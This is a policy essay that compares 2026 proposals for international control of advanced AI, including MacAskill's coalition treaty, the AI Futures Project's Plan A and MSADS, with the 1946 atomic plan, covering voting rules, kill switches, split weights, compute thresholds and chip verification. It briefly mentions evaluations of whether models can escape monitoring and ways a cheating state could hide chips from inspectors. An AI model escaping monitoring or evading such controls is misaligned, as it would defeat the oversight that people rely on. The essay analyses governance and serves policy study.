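Forethought's draft treaty requires a two-thirds vote for major decisions, which include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting limits on the values it is trained to follow, deploying a model, releasing its weights, ruling that a country is not in good standing, and amending the treaty. If all the equity carries votes, the nine founders have 67%, just enough to pass these decisions over the objections of the rest of the world, which has 33%. The eight founders other than the United States hold about 1.9% each on average, so if one of average size refused, the United States would have to find support outside the group.

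Companies may buy equity but may not vote with it, so the United States could have a larger share of the vote than its 52% of the equity. The draft requires two-thirds of the "vote share" for major decisions, and this presumably excludes equity held by companies. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%, unless unsold equity counted.

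Countries in good standing make the problem worse if they cannot vote. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members would get profits only. The table shows the American share of the votes in both cases:

| Equity that companies hold or nobody has bought | If countries in good standing vote | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.0% | 57.8% |
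| 12% | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| 22% | 66.7% | 76.5% |
| 23% | 67.5% | 77.6% |

In the first case, companies would have to buy nearly everything on offer before the United States could act alone, but in the second, only about half. Once the United States had two-thirds, it could amend the treaty, including the voting rules.

This looks like an oversight in the draft, because MacAskill's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision. That means six of the nine, so the United States would need five partners, and any four founders could block a decision. Even the Five Eyes together would need one of the chip-supplying countries. A final treaty would have to include this condition or copy Intelsat's rule, which required a fixed number of votes in addition to the American ones, however many votes the Americans had.

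### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill's argument that the members of a coalition would check each other is weaker when one country has 52% of the votes. A voting rule also would not stop Washington from seizing the data centres once they had produced AGI, so he adds physical protections.

Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, where electricity is relatively cheap, and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. MacAskill does not say whether one leader could shut everything down or several would have to act together. If one leader could, any founding country, including New Zealand, could halt the project after losing a vote.

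He suspects that the United States would refuse, and mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. But if the founders divided the chips like their equity, the other eight would own 15 of every 67, and destroying them would deprive the United States of only 22% of the project's computing power. The allies would be in a much stronger position if they owned half the chips, to match the half of the data centres on their soil.

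The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that nobody could read them unless six founders agreed. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a well-known method from cryptography. In practice the project would probably split the key rather than the weights, which are very large. It would treat the key as a number *s*, pick five more numbers at random, and use all six to define a curve:

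f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The first founder gets the value f(1), the second gets f(2), and so on up to f(9). Six points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so any six founders can reconstruct it and find the key, which is f(0). Five points are not, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through all five. Five founders who pool their shares therefore learn nothing. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.)

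The method protects a model only while it is stored. To run the model, a data centre has to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the building might then copy them unless the chips prevent it. Unlocking the weights also depends on the number of founders who agree, not on their voting power. Six allies could therefore unlock the weights without American consent, although they could not win a vote to release them. The United States would probably ask for a share without which nobody could unlock the weights.

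### Most of 2026's Claude models fall below the threshold

The monopoly would start at 10^27 FLOP, which looks too high now that Kaplan has disclosed that most of 2026's Claude models took less than 10^26. Radar Digital reports that some of the models below 10^26 set new performance records. In the forum thread about the disclosure, backslashN adds that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Anthropic could therefore have built most of its models that year without involving MacAskill's project, using less than a tenth of the compute allowed for each.

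Its largest models may have used more. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0 and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for a bigger model whose training Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. If he is right, the first model the treaty would have covered does not exist yet.

Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that even a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised his post explaining the company's position in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of MacAskill's 10^27. Regulation can reasonably start at a lower threshold than a ban, since it still lets the company build the model. McCandlish also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so 10^27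 might catch more of their models. But a monopoly on AGI would achieve little if a leading company could work at the frontier without reaching the threshold.

MacAskill chose the threshold to stop outsiders from automating AI research, and the gap does the most harm there. IT之家 reports McCandlish's view that progress could speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. A company could then automate AI research with a model below the threshold. McCandlish's prediction also counts against MacAskill's newer, calmer view of how fast AI might improve itself, though it comes from someone at an AI company and is far from proof.

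The draft treaty allows the project to lower the threshold, but better methods would keep weakening it, as they would have weakened MAGIC's. Anthropic has proposed basing limits on several direct measurements instead. According to Radar Digital, these would cover what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal work.

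The last measurement fits MacAskill's purpose much better than counting FLOP. But it would require evaluators at every company that might be close, and they would have to judge what each model was for, which the 1946 plan had tried to avoid.

### Why Washington might agree

The United States could build AGI without its allies' permission, so MacAskill has to explain why it would share any control. He lists inducements and threats. Partners would share the cost. Foreign scientists might be more willing to help, and so might Americans who would hesitate to work for their own government. Allies could give the project priority for chips and refuse to supply countries that broke the rules.

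Cost is probably the weakest of these reasons. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. But if the growth rates in the bridge-power blueprint held for two years beyond its projections, the leading run would cost about $38 billion in 2030 and the leading computing cluster about $74 billion, well within what American companies already spend. Even at $1 trillion, the eight allies' 15% would be $150 billion, so the United States would still need to find most of the money.

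Chips are a better reason, because the United States cannot yet replace the Dutch machines that make them. Allies could threaten to withhold those machines or sell them to China. They could also close their markets to American AI, stop their citizens from working on it, or start a rival project. At the extreme, some countries might threaten to attack American data centres. MacAskill admits that most of this is far from anything governments would consider today, but argues that the threats would not have to be very convincing, since the United States would be giving up so little.

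He thinks everything depends on what American leaders believe. If they expect AI to be about as important as electricity, sharing costs matters more and the threats sound absurd. If they expect training to become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, allies might really fear losing all their power, and Washington might concede a lot to prevent a war. He considers the first belief more likely, but thinks the project has a better chance under the second. The plan is therefore best suited to a crisis that he does not expect. Even in that crisis it might come too late, because a government that believed it was months from superintelligence would be tempted to finish alone.

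He suggests that the smaller democracies form a group before they negotiate, as European countries did over Intelsat. This is sensible whatever happens, because a single ally with 2% of the equity has little to bargain with, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany together could delay the supply of chips.

### A majority owner in place of a neutral Authority

MacAskill's design never mentions the 1946 plan. It nevertheless preserves two of that plan's features that most other proposals lose, the ban on outside work and the spreading of sites:

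| Feature of the 1946 Authority | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|
| Nations and citizens lose the right to do dangerous work | Kept above 10^27 FLOP, unless the project gives permission |
| An international body owns and runs that work | Partly kept; the project owns the models, companies build them, and one country has a majority |
| It controls the raw material from the mine onwards | Weakened to control over who may buy advanced chips |
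| Safe work stays in national and private hands, under licence | Kept below the threshold, without licences |
| It does its own research, including dangerous research | Kept, through contractors |
| Plants and stockpiles are spread among countries | Kept, though half the computing stays in the United States |
| The leading state hands over knowledge and plants in stages | Dropped; a later renegotiation might reduce American control |

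MacAskill's proposal keeps the sixth feature in a changed form. The 1946 plan would have spread plants among rival countries, whereas MacAskill would put all the data centres in the United States and countries friendly to it. This would protect US allies from the United States, but it would give China no protection from the coalition.

China would have little reason to join on these terms. Suppose it bought the entire 23% and received about 0.9% more as its share of the equity for countries in good standing. It would have fewer than a quarter of the votes, too few to block even a major decision, and no data centre, kill switch or share of the weights. In return it would have to stop its own frontier training. Bostrom thought Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan because other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union, and under this proposal one country could outvote China by itself.

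If China stayed out, its companies could keep training large models, and the project would have a legal monopoly only among its members. The penalty, exclusion from AI-related trade, would hurt less once China could make its own advanced chips. MacAskill lists this as a disadvantage compared with a project under the United Nations, which would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. He prefers the coalition because it would need fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and could not be blocked in the Security Council.

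The draft treaty promises a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members made a similar promise and kept it, but by then everyone expected America's technical lead to shrink, and Europe's bargaining position had improved. AGI could instead widen America's lead and weaken its allies' position. If it made the project as powerful as MacAskill fears, the allies would be renegotiating with a majority owner that needed their chips less than it did when they signed.

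## 2026: Verified national programmes and the first official talks

William MacAskill wanted a coalition to hold a monopoly on AGI. Other proposals from 2026 are meant to end the race, the main benefit of a joint project, without giving one group of countries a monopoly. In the most detailed of them, companies would keep building AI under their own governments, and each government could monitor the other's data centres and, if necessary, disable them.

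### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. It recommends a plan, told as a year-by-year story, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team's earlier scenario, AI 2027, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo defended the new plan at length in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan, explains its mechanics in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

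The deal would work like this:

1. The two governments order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check the factories.
2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres that use a power station's worth of electricity, and sales records lead to many of the rest.
3. They move nearly all the chips into licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where each side's auditors can inspect the other's monitoring equipment.
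4. They agree on a ceiling for what AI may be able to do, and raise it in both countries at the same time.

Existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would train the models. Each government would regulate its own companies, and there would be no global regulator. The companies would have to publish their training methods, safety techniques and a running record of what their research data centres are doing. In the story, AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and the governments hold it there while vast numbers of these systems work on alignment. Other countries join almost as observers and follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth.

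The plan puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

### What the two sides could hide

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres that governments could declare. Alexander says the team thinks the two countries could trace 98.5% of individual chips. Monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars at first, then add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. On the roughly $300 billion that American companies planned to spend in 2025, that would be $0.3–3 billion. This is cheap, but the devices would take another one or two years to develop.

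The missing 1.5% could still include many chips, and Kokotajlo discusses a secret project with 100,000. If these were H100s, they would complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, which is more computation than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 Claude models. A cheat could probably train something close to the best AI of 2026. The plan assumes only that the cheat would stay behind the open projects, which would have about 65 times as many chips. Alexander reports the team's estimate that runaway progress would take more than a decade on the hidden chips.

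That estimate depends on how quickly methods improve, and under the publication rule a secret project would learn everything the open ones discover. The plan is therefore meant to hold back new methods and let most progress come from additional chips. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, one commenter reports that one of the plan's authors agreed that regulators would have to do most of the work of holding back methods, because publication alone would not discourage companies enough.

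Kokotajlo argues that if a small secret cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could get there within months today, which makes a deal even more urgent. This is a good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't make one easier to enforce.

Some of China's chips were smuggled in, in breach of American export controls, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are. Even if it wanted a deal, it might be unable to prove that it was complying. Kokotajlo would have the United States either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

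### Inspection by everyone

Plan A combines national ownership with outside inspection, the arrangement that the 1946 consultants started with and then gave up. Somebody would therefore have to judge whether each large training run was safe.

The consultants thought able scientists would not want a policing job. Kokotajlo's solution is to let everybody inspect. Academics, foreign governments and competing companies would all read the research records as they appeared, and competitors would have a good reason to point out dangers that a company would prefer to ignore. He thinks this would work better than monthly visits by government auditors, since a company could do what it liked between visits or pass off dangerous training as harmless alignment research. This would improve on the inspectorate of the 1940s, provided the monitoring equipment can show that the published records are complete.

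Someone still has to act on what the records show, and Kokotajlo says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement imagined how this might happen. A lenient Indian regulator approves an Indian company's new set of training data, and the company publishes a vague paper about it. Academics notice that the model seems cleverer and write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff and is also dealing with complaints about bias and harm to fish. By the time the two regulators have talked, other companies have copied the method, and no president wants a crisis over it. The reader doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than half.

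### Why the plan avoids a merger

A joint laboratory would remove some of these problems, because its members would share one staff and one set of records. Like Hadshar and Davidson, Kokotajlo objects that it would concentrate power. He told 80,000 Hours that any monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible, since a few chief executives or one president could end up commanding armies of very intelligent machines. If progress is slow and research is public, other companies and countries can catch up, and customers can choose between similar models.

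In a reply printed with *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the LessWrong forum, a co-author of the plan concedes that some earlier proposals from people worried about AI safety did concentrate power, and says the team worked hard to avoid this. Alexander's precedents, New START and the nuclear agreement with Iran, differ from the Baruch Plan because they limited national programmes without replacing them. He cites them mainly as a warning that such deals break down, which is why the plan aims to finish its work on alignment within a decade or two.

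A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement thought the team had overlooked a likely alternative to its plan, that the American government would take over the AI companies. The reader doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. If the reader is right, Plan A could end up as two national projects monitoring each other. They would still be easier to verify than two secret projects, but would offer much less protection against concentrated power.

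### Data centres within the rival's reach

A slowdown creates its own danger, because computing power keeps growing while the deal lasts and the race would restart much faster if the deal collapsed. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. If the deal collapses, he wants both sides to be roughly back where they began, which means destroying the data centres built since the deal.

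He suggests using two methods together. New chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. In case someone found a way around that, the United States would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal failed, each side could seize the other's sites without having to fire missiles at the other's home territory. The staff would presumably wreck the chips first. The idea resembles Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal for deterrence by sabotage.

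The 1946 rule on spreading plants also relied on geography, but it would have left the other countries with plants of their own after a seizure, while Kokotajlo's rule would leave nobody with the new data centres. His rule suits AI better in one respect, because a country that seized a working data centre could use it at once, whereas making bombs took time.

The scheme depends on other countries agreeing to host the sites. When the interviewer suggested that Canadians might object, Kokotajlo said that some other country would accept in return for money, influence or part-ownership of the sites. But the hosts would risk two great powers fighting over buildings on their territory, and few countries border the relevant power.

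A more serious problem is that neither side may be willing to carry out the threat, because destroying the rival's data centres would mean losing its own. Suppose a government values everything it would lose in a catastrophe at 100 and its own new data centres at 10. It should act only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 10%. If the economy comes to depend on AI and the value of the data centres rises to 50, the threshold rises to 50%, so the threat gets weaker as AI becomes more important. In the plan's scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37, so by then the loss would be enormous.

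Kokotajlo wants anyone who destroys data centres to lose a lot by doing so, so that nobody does it over a tariff dispute. He adds that if other countries let a risky project continue, they must have judged it fairly safe. On the numbers above, though, a government could let a project continue while believing it had a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe.

Tom Davidson would avoid the problem by restricting new data centres and letting software improve, so that a breakdown would release less stored-up computing power. Kokotajlo found this reasonable, but noted that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that safe methods may need more computing power than unsafe ones. A reader suggested destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, and guessed that rebuilding would take 10–20 years. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as his own plan or better, but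 worried that 100,000 hidden chips would give a cheat a much bigger advantage if few other chips existed.

### Who would settle a dispute

Plan A describes in detail how the two countries would watch and threaten each other, but says little about how they would decide what to forbid. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the governments act through a "Consortium" that bans a training method if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, object. The critique argues that neither government would expose its economy to its main rival without first knowing how they would settle disagreements.

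It also describes how a country could abuse the threat. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both sides' data centres. Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would have to argue about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

The plan's author replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions. That is fair, but any voting rule raises the difficulty that Baruch and Gromyko faced. Two members have no majority to settle a disagreement, and if more join, either power could be outvoted.

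The two sides would also bargain over who is ahead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is most likely to refuse the terms that would attract China, namely access to American methods and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Kokotajlo agrees that Chinese leaders probably do not want a deal yet, since they seem to expect time to favour them. He thinks they may change their minds if they conclude that China cannot catch up.

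Verification would reduce individuals' privacy. The LessWrong critique says governments could read almost everything that people and businesses send to AI systems by tapping the data centres' optical cables. The plan would set aside computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips for services that keep no record of conversations, and allow up to a million times as much, equal to 100 billion chips, for services without that guarantee. The plan's author answered that it would still work if the services that keep no record had a much larger share.

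Since publishing the plan, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to follow. He suggests requiring American companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. That would cut the computing power for research by 60%, and he guesses it would slow progress by 25–50%. He expects it to slow China too, because Chinese companies copy so much American work. The United States could do this without a treaty, though it would give up some of its lead before China had promised anything.

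### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

Another plan from 2026, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), combines deterrence with an international monopoly. It would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources to gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities, starting with existing data centres and merging some of them over time. The organisation would oversee the development of safe AI there, monitor what people used it for, and share the resulting technology among members.

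The plan takes its central idea, an international monopoly on AI work above a compute threshold, from MAGIC. As in MAGIC, the threshold would fall as methods improved, so the monopoly would grow. The plan goes further by controlling the computers that run finished models as well as those that train them. Its author argues that countries with equally good AI would otherwise still race to use it, handing more and more decisions to machines to keep up. Countries would later get back more of the computing power for approved uses, under quotas that could reflect population and need.

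The MAGIC proposal called for a sealed site that nobody could break into. Under MSADS, members would keep the power to stop the organisation. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off its computers remotely. The facilities would also be far from cities, so that as a last resort a single state could bomb them without killing many people.

The remote switch is a sensible compromise between a national veto and majority rule. With nine members, three would have to agree to a halt. If each independently had a 10% chance of wanting one, the chance of a halt would be about 5%, compared with 61% if any one member could order it. The switch also replaces the protection that the 1946 consultants sought by spreading out plants, since the other members could turn off a facility that its host had seized. This would not help if the host had already copied the models onto computers without the switch.

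For its early years the organisation would have a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put French and German heavy industry under a common authority after the Second World War. Governments signed the Community's founding treaty about eleven months after France proposed it in May 1950, and its institutions began work in the summer of 1952. But its members were six neighbouring countries in western Europe, and it did not have to manage a contest for dominance between the United States and China.

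The most alarming part of the proposal is how the organisation would be created. France, Britain and other European countries would form a coalition and warn that they regard certain AI projects outside a cooperative framework as a threat to their survival. They would leave the exact limits vague and describe a series of responses, from trade restrictions and sabotage up to missile strikes on data centres, even those of an ally. The author expects this to make people take cooperation seriously, but admits to being unsure whether it would do more good than harm. A threat to bomb American data centres could just as easily convince the US government that it needed to build AGI first.

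The two plans keep different parts of the 1946 design:

| Feature of the 1946 Authority | Plan A | MSADS |
|---|---|---|
| Nations and citizens lose the right to do dangerous work | Weakened to a shared ceiling on what AI may be able to do | Kept, above a threshold that falls over time |
| An international body owns and runs that work | Dropped | Mostly kept; the body supervises the work and controls the computers |
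| It controls the raw material from the mine onwards | Partly kept; two governments control chip sales and trace existing chips | Largely kept; the body tracks chips from the factory and gathers most of them |
| Safe work stays in national and private hands, under licence | Companies do the most advanced work too, under national regulators | Kept below the threshold, with monitored use of the body's models |
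| It does its own research, including dangerous research | Absent | Kept |
| Plants and stockpiles are spread among countries | Changed; new data centres stand within the rival's reach | Changed; members can disable a few remote sites |
| The leading state hands over knowledge and plants in stages | Changed; companies publish their research | Left open |

Most of the earlier proposals track new chips or restrict their export, but these two would also account for nearly all existing chips (third row). This is the closest any of the proposals comes to the 1946 plan's control of uranium.

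### Company heads and governments

Company heads have suggested both a joint laboratory and an inspectorate. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of a CERN-like collaboration on AI. At the AI summit in India the next month, the heads of AI companies called for oversight like that of the IAEA, an approach that critics of new laboratories also prefer. The companies had no obligation to act on either idea, and they continued to compete.

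After a summit in September, the United States announced the dialogue that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on in May, along with a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Plan A would require much more, because each government would have to show the other its data centres before anything went wrong.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but did not say what these were. The Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said more specifically that the two sides had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

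On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants the group's members to adopt the compact. Disclosure and outside checks are also part of Plan A, so the compact could be a first step towards it. But Burnham's proposal is a set of principles and includes no limit on computing power or means of stopping a project.

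None of these talks has produced an official proposal for a joint laboratory. As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have proposed one that would include both the United States and China, or to have offered to place its country's frontier AI work under an international body.
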